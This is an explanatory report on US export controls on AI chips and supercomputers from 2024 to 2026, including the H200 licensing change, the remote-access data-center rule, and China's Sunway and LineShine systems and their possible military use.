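BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed the controls on advanced computing, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and extended them to high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of stacks of DRAM placed beside an AI processor, and it supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from being idle much of the time. The 2022 test had excluded memory connections, so a Chinese company with its own AI processor could still buy this memory abroad.

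BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List at the same time. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the additions included Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean entities as well as Chinese ones, and countries such as Japan and the Netherlands could earn exemptions by adopting similar controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a new license exception for limited sales to less advanced factories, which lets American companies keep some of their trade in older technology.

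In January 2025 BIS added due diligence measures for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry may not know whether a customer's design is an AI chip, and the customer may lie about it. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the public had asked for clearer procedures. BIS responded by presuming that certain advanced logic chips are data-center chips in class 3A090.a unless the foundry can show otherwise. It can do so, for example, if BIS has approved the designer or the company that packages the chip. BIS (2026) later postponed one of the scheme's deadlines, originally set for April 13, 2026.

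The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled the files that contain certain trained AI models. American companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, a decision that Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

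### The H200 and sales to China

In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents, along with less advanced chips. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of around 15,800, more than three times that of the A100, which BIS restricted in 2022.

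The conditions appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau. The exports must not divert foundry capacity from American customers, and the Chinese recipient must screen its users to keep prohibited parties from accessing the chips remotely.

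End-use controls still apply. The H200 has the same double-precision speed as the H100, so about 1,500 of them in one place would reach 100 petaflops. A large order might therefore fall under the supercomputer control, at least for the equipment around the chips.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* acknowledges that chip restrictions have a commercial cost but argues that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have and help it build better AI models. This argument seems right, though incomplete. The 50 percent cap limits China's share of the supply, but the number of chips sold to China can still grow as fast as American demand.

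### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could use chips without importing them. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). CSIS reported in *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* that iFlytek, one of the AI companies with the Footnote 4 mark, had used A100s by renting access through third parties.

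The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS regulate remote access directly, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. BIS's rule of November 19, 2026 works through the chips instead. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data center's owner also needs one if it starts supplying that much later on. BIS reviews applications case by case. (The rule writes "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier ones wrote "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.)

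An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so about 2,400 of them reach the threshold. The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of around 15,800, so about 760 H100s are enough, or 95 servers with eight chips each. BIS's definition of a supercomputer takes roughly twice as many H100s to meet. Chips at different sites count together toward the threshold if the operator runs them as one linked system.

Unlike the supercomputer rule, which depends on where the machine is, the new rule depends on where the customer comes from. It covers a Shenzhen company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, even though the chips never enter China. The rule adds little for a machine in Wuxi, because advanced chips bound for China already needed a license. It matters more for training AI models than for weapons research, since a weapons laboratory would be reluctant to run secret simulations on a foreign company's computers.

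Data centers that already supplied this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS exempted the kind of recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use because it considers them less of a threat. It also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American-headquartered companies are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and one company, Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

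The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Supporters of a rule limiting remote access to chips had a strong case, because renting them had become "a path of least resistance" around the export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Writing about the bills in Congress in *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum accepted that such limits would probably hamper foreign adversaries but warned that they would also slow AI development in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*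 (2026).

Data center operators may have a more immediate objection to the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of these assertions "significant but contestable", and operators who had relied on BIS's advice since 2009 have reason to contest them.

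## What happened to supercomputing at Wuxi and in China

TaihuLight's successor was running before BIS listed the Wuxi center, so that listing could not have prevented or prompted it. China Daily's *Superfast computer starts up in Shandong* (2018) reported that a prototype was working in August 2018 and that Yang Meihong, director of the supercomputing center in Jinan, expected an exascale machine between mid-2020 and mid-2021. The full machine ran the Linpack test in March 2021, according to The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, and BIS listed the Wuxi center a few weeks later. The 2019 listing of Jiangnan, the military institute associated with the Sunway processors, came early enough to interfere with construction, but the machine was still completed.

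### The newer Sunway machine

Reporters call the machine OceanLight or OceanLite, while Chinese researchers usually write "new Sunway". Most reports place it at the Wuxi center, a location that Data Center Dynamics traces to an anonymous source. Lockwood, a supercomputing researcher who keeps public notes on large machines, writes that it is "maybe" in Qingdao, which is possible because a marine laboratory there helped develop the prototype.

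The machine's performance is also known only from secondhand reports. Data Center Dynamics gives a peak of about 1.3 exaflops (1,300 petaflops) and a sustained speed of 1.05 exaflops. Published papers make these figures believable. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, discussed below, describes a run on 107,520 of the machine's SW26010-Pro processors. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* rates each processor at 14.03 trillion double-precision operations a second, which gives a total peak of about 1.5 exaflops, fifteen times the threshold BIS later set for a supercomputer.

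Each SW26010-Pro is more than four times as fast as TaihuLight's processor, but its memory is slow. It can fetch 307 gigabytes a second, so to stay fully busy it has to perform about 365 operations on every 64-bit number it fetches, and many scientific programs perform far fewer.

The Next Platform writes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the processor on a 14-nanometer process, but gives no source. The researchers who used the machine call the processor "homegrown", which could refer only to the design. If The Next Platform is right, SMIC used technology just advanced enough to fall under the restrictions BIS set for chip factories in October 2022. Making more processors would then depend on a factory that has trouble buying American tools and parts.

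The best-known work done on the machine is *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), which won that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing. "Quantum supremacy" is when a quantum computer does something that no ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time. The team used nearly 42 million cores to simulate a random quantum circuit, a standard task for claiming supremacy, which weakened such claims. Lockwood puts the speed at 1.2 exaflops in single precision.

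Other teams have used the machine to model the climate, as in *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024), and to simulate gas flow in turbines. It was still in use in August 2025, when *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) described tests on it. By then, BIS had banned unlicensed repair parts for almost three years. The operators may have stockpiled parts, or the machine may need few American ones because its processors are Chinese.

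### Training AI models on Sunway

In the BaGuaLu experiment, researchers used the new Sunway to train very large AI models. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He, Qiu et al., 2022) reported that their software could train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in an AI model, at more than 1 exaflop in mixed precision, and that it had the "capability" to train one with 174 trillion. The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* repeated a report that the program had actually run at the larger size.

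A model with 174 trillion parameters would probably fit in the machine's memory, though The Next Platform could not see how. The experiment used 96,000 processors with 96 gigabytes of memory each, which leaves about 53 bytes for each parameter, and common training methods need fewer than 20. But fitting a model in memory is much easier than training it to completion. The Decoder reported that the initial test trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters and that the larger sizes were demonstrations. The models also used a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the network for each input, so they need less computing than their parameter counts suggest.

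At 16-bit precision, the whole machine has a theoretical peak of about 5.9 exaflops, roughly the same as 6,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider sales of H200s to China. For AI training, then, China's access to chips like these matters much more than whether Wuxi can add more Sunway cabinets.

### China's withdrawal from the TOP500

A score of 1.05 exaflops would easily have put the new Sunway first on the June 2021 TOP500 list, since the leader, Japan's Fugaku, had 442 petaflops. China never submitted the Sunway or a second exascale machine, from the Tianhe line, which reportedly also ran Linpack in March 2021.

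Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023 and connects it with years of export controls. That date may fit ordinary systems, but the most powerful ones were already missing in 2021. China has not explained why. The Next Platform speculated that China did not want to publish a score that the American Frontier would soon beat. Protecting suppliers seems at least as good a reason, since BIS used public information about Tianhe-2's components to justify a listing in 2015 and listed companies in March 2025 for helping Sugon manufacture exascale computers.

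China had 227 systems on the November 2019 TOP500 list and the United States had 118, according to CDRinfo. China's count fell to 173 in mid-2022 and to 40 in November 2025, the latter according to Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). It fell again in 2026, to 30 in June, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and to 18 in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The United States had 163 systems on the November 2026 list.

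China's count on the list could fall by 200 without China dismantling any supercomputers, because a system drops off when 500 faster ones have submitted scores. A country that submits almost nothing gradually disappears from the list. In November 2026 only 27 new systems joined, and at least 13 of the 27 they displaced must have been Chinese.

The ranking is therefore a poor measure of China's computing power. TOP500 (2025) counted four exascale systems in November 2025, none of them Chinese. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes work on an exascale machine called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. The paper's hardware description does not name the chipmakers. The November 2026 ranking includes no such system. Many large American machines are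 missing too, because cloud and AI companies mostly do not compete. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that if they did, the current leader "would not crack the top five".

### LineShine

That leader is LineShine, a Chinese system at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, which took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November. BIS had listed the Shenzhen center in April 2021 and given it the Footnote 4 mark in October 2022. Hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). LineShine is therefore a fair test of what a listed center could build under the controls, unlike the new Sunway.

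LineShine contains 45,360 LX2 processors. That is only about a tenth more processors than TaihuLight, which used a different model, but LineShine's Linpack score is almost 24 times as high. The table compares LineShine with the three American exascale machines, using figures from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and the June TOP500 list. The mixed-precision test resembles AI work more closely than Linpack does.

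| | LineShine | El Capitan | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (exaflops) | 2.20 | 1.81 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| HPCG (petaflops) | 22.0 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| Mixed precision (exaflops) | 7.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| Power (megawatts) | 42.2 | 29.7 | 24.6 | 38.7 |
| Linpack gigaflops per watt | 52 | 61 | 55 | 26 |

LineShine also leads on HPCG, the memory-heavy test on which TaihuLight did badly. It is weaker on AI-like work and energy efficiency. It uses about 17 percent more power than it would at El Capitan's efficiency. It is also slightly less efficient than Frontier, which already led the ranking in 2022, but twice as efficient as Aurora, which uses Intel chips.

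Shenzhen Government Online describes the hardware and software as "fully domestically developed". For the software this is an exaggeration, since LineShine runs PyTorch and other international open-source programs. The processor also uses an instruction set from the British company Arm. Dongarra writes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are "not stated". Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, attributes the chip to Huawei. Lockwood notes that the machine runs Huawei's mathematical software, which is consistent with that attribution but does not prove it. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* infers that the chip was made with SMIC's 7-nanometer process, but only by eliminating other possibilities.

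### Evidence of military use

Most of the public evidence about weapons concerns Phytium and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Mianyang, Sichuan, not Wuxi. The Washington Post investigated the connection between the two in April 2021 (reprinted by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). The center has 18 wind tunnels, and its director is a major general. It announced a supercomputer in 2016, and its scientists published papers in 2018 and 2019 that mention calculations on Phytium chips.

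A military-run laboratory's own papers show that it used Phytium's chips for aerodynamics, but they do not discuss hypersonic weapons. The claim that the computer simulates hypersonic missiles comes from former US officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous. It is a reasonable inference, since the center works on hypersonics and a designer has to test hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip, the Taiwanese company that finished its chip designs, stating that the chips were not for military use, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's papers.

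Ye Youda, a Chinese aerodynamics researcher in Mianyang, provides more direct evidence. Chen's *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* reports that Ye complained in writing that a computer used in a hypersonic weapons project had a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. If so, the project used a supercomputer, and a faster one would have helped. The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* is weaker evidence, since it says only that a vehicle China may have tested "may have been modeled" on computers with Phytium chips.

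The Mianyang case is better evidence for the Entity List than for the 100-petaflop threshold. The Post called the 2016 computer "petascale", which means at least one petaflop. It was almost certainly well below 100, because the fastest computer in the world in May 2016 had a peak of about 50 petaflops. BIS had already listed the Mianyang center in 1999. The center's route to better chips was Phytium, which BIS listed in 2021 and cut off from foreign factories with Footnote 4 in 2022.

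There is no comparable public evidence for the Wuxi center. Its staff have published on subjects such as turbine flow, which matters for both power stations and military jet engines. Weapons work would be secret, so its absence from journals proves little. The United States uses El Capitan to maintain its nuclear weapons, and China may well use some of its supercomputers the same way, but this is an argument from analogy.

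### Whether the controls worked

Supporters of the controls can point to limits on the quality and number of chips that China can make. Goodrich said China hoped "to convince the world export controls are useless" and hoped people would ignore the details. LineShine has no separate AI accelerators, and Reuters thought this was probably because the tools for making advanced AI chips are under US control. Chinese factories still rely on foreign equipment. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed people, reported that SMIC had used American machines to make Huawei's 7-nanometer phone processor.

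But a design without accelerators does not prove a shortage. Japan's Fugaku has none either, and Japan can buy whatever chips it likes. Dongarra presents LineShine's approach, which builds the circuits for matrix arithmetic into the main processor, as a new direction for supercomputers. The LX2 would even count as an advanced AI chip by BIS's measure. Dongarra's figures imply about 960 trillion 8-bit operations a second per processor, which gives a TPP of around 7,700. That is above the threshold of 4,800 and about half the H200's score. A state-funded center can evidently pay for the extra electricity. A limit on how many of these chips China can make would be more serious, and nobody outside China knows that number.

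Critics answer that the controls pushed China to replace American technology sooner. China's foreign ministry predicted this when BIS listed the Wuxi center, and Peddie considers LineShine proof that the controls did not stop China's ambitions. Work on the hardware began the year after the October 2022 rules, which is consistent with the critics' view. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China Telecom also entered a system with Chinese processors from Hygon (spelled "Higon" by BIS) and Chinese accelerators from MetaX. But the first Sunway chip dates from 2006, and TaihuLight had Chinese processors five years before BIS listed Wuxi. China would probably have built another large machine after 2021 anyway, though the controls may have affected how much of it was Chinese, and how soon.

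It is easier to see that outsiders now know less about Chinese supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* described a machine at Wuxi as new and as having more processors than its predecessor. But the older machine had already used 41.9 million cores in 2021, more than twice the number in the article, so the "new" machine was more likely a part of it. Researchers have continued to describe their hardware in journals, though, and LineShine's chief designer presented that machine at a conference in Germany. The controls probably encouraged the secrecy, but they do not require it, and China could end it at any time.

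Harm to civilian science is plausible, because a listed center needs a license for American parts even for climate modeling. Published work shows little sign of such harm. In the *SC23 Proceedings* (2023), Wuxi staff are listed as co-authors of the turbine study with researchers from Cambridge, Florida and Illinois. The Entity List restricts exports, not joint authorship. However, projects that scientists gave up because they could not get equipment or foreign partners would not appear in published papers.

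It is hard to separate the effects of the different controls. A factory in Taiwan could make the SW26010-Pro for an ordinary Chinese customer, since the chip's TPP of about 900 is far below the AI-chip thresholds. Footnote 4 and the supercomputer rule stop it from making the chip for Wuxi. These two rules explain less about LineShine, because the AI-chip rule would very probably have blocked foreign production of the LX2 even for an unlisted buyer. China has difficulty making efficient processors in large numbers because of the controls on factories and tools, which would apply even if BIS had never written a supercomputer rule.
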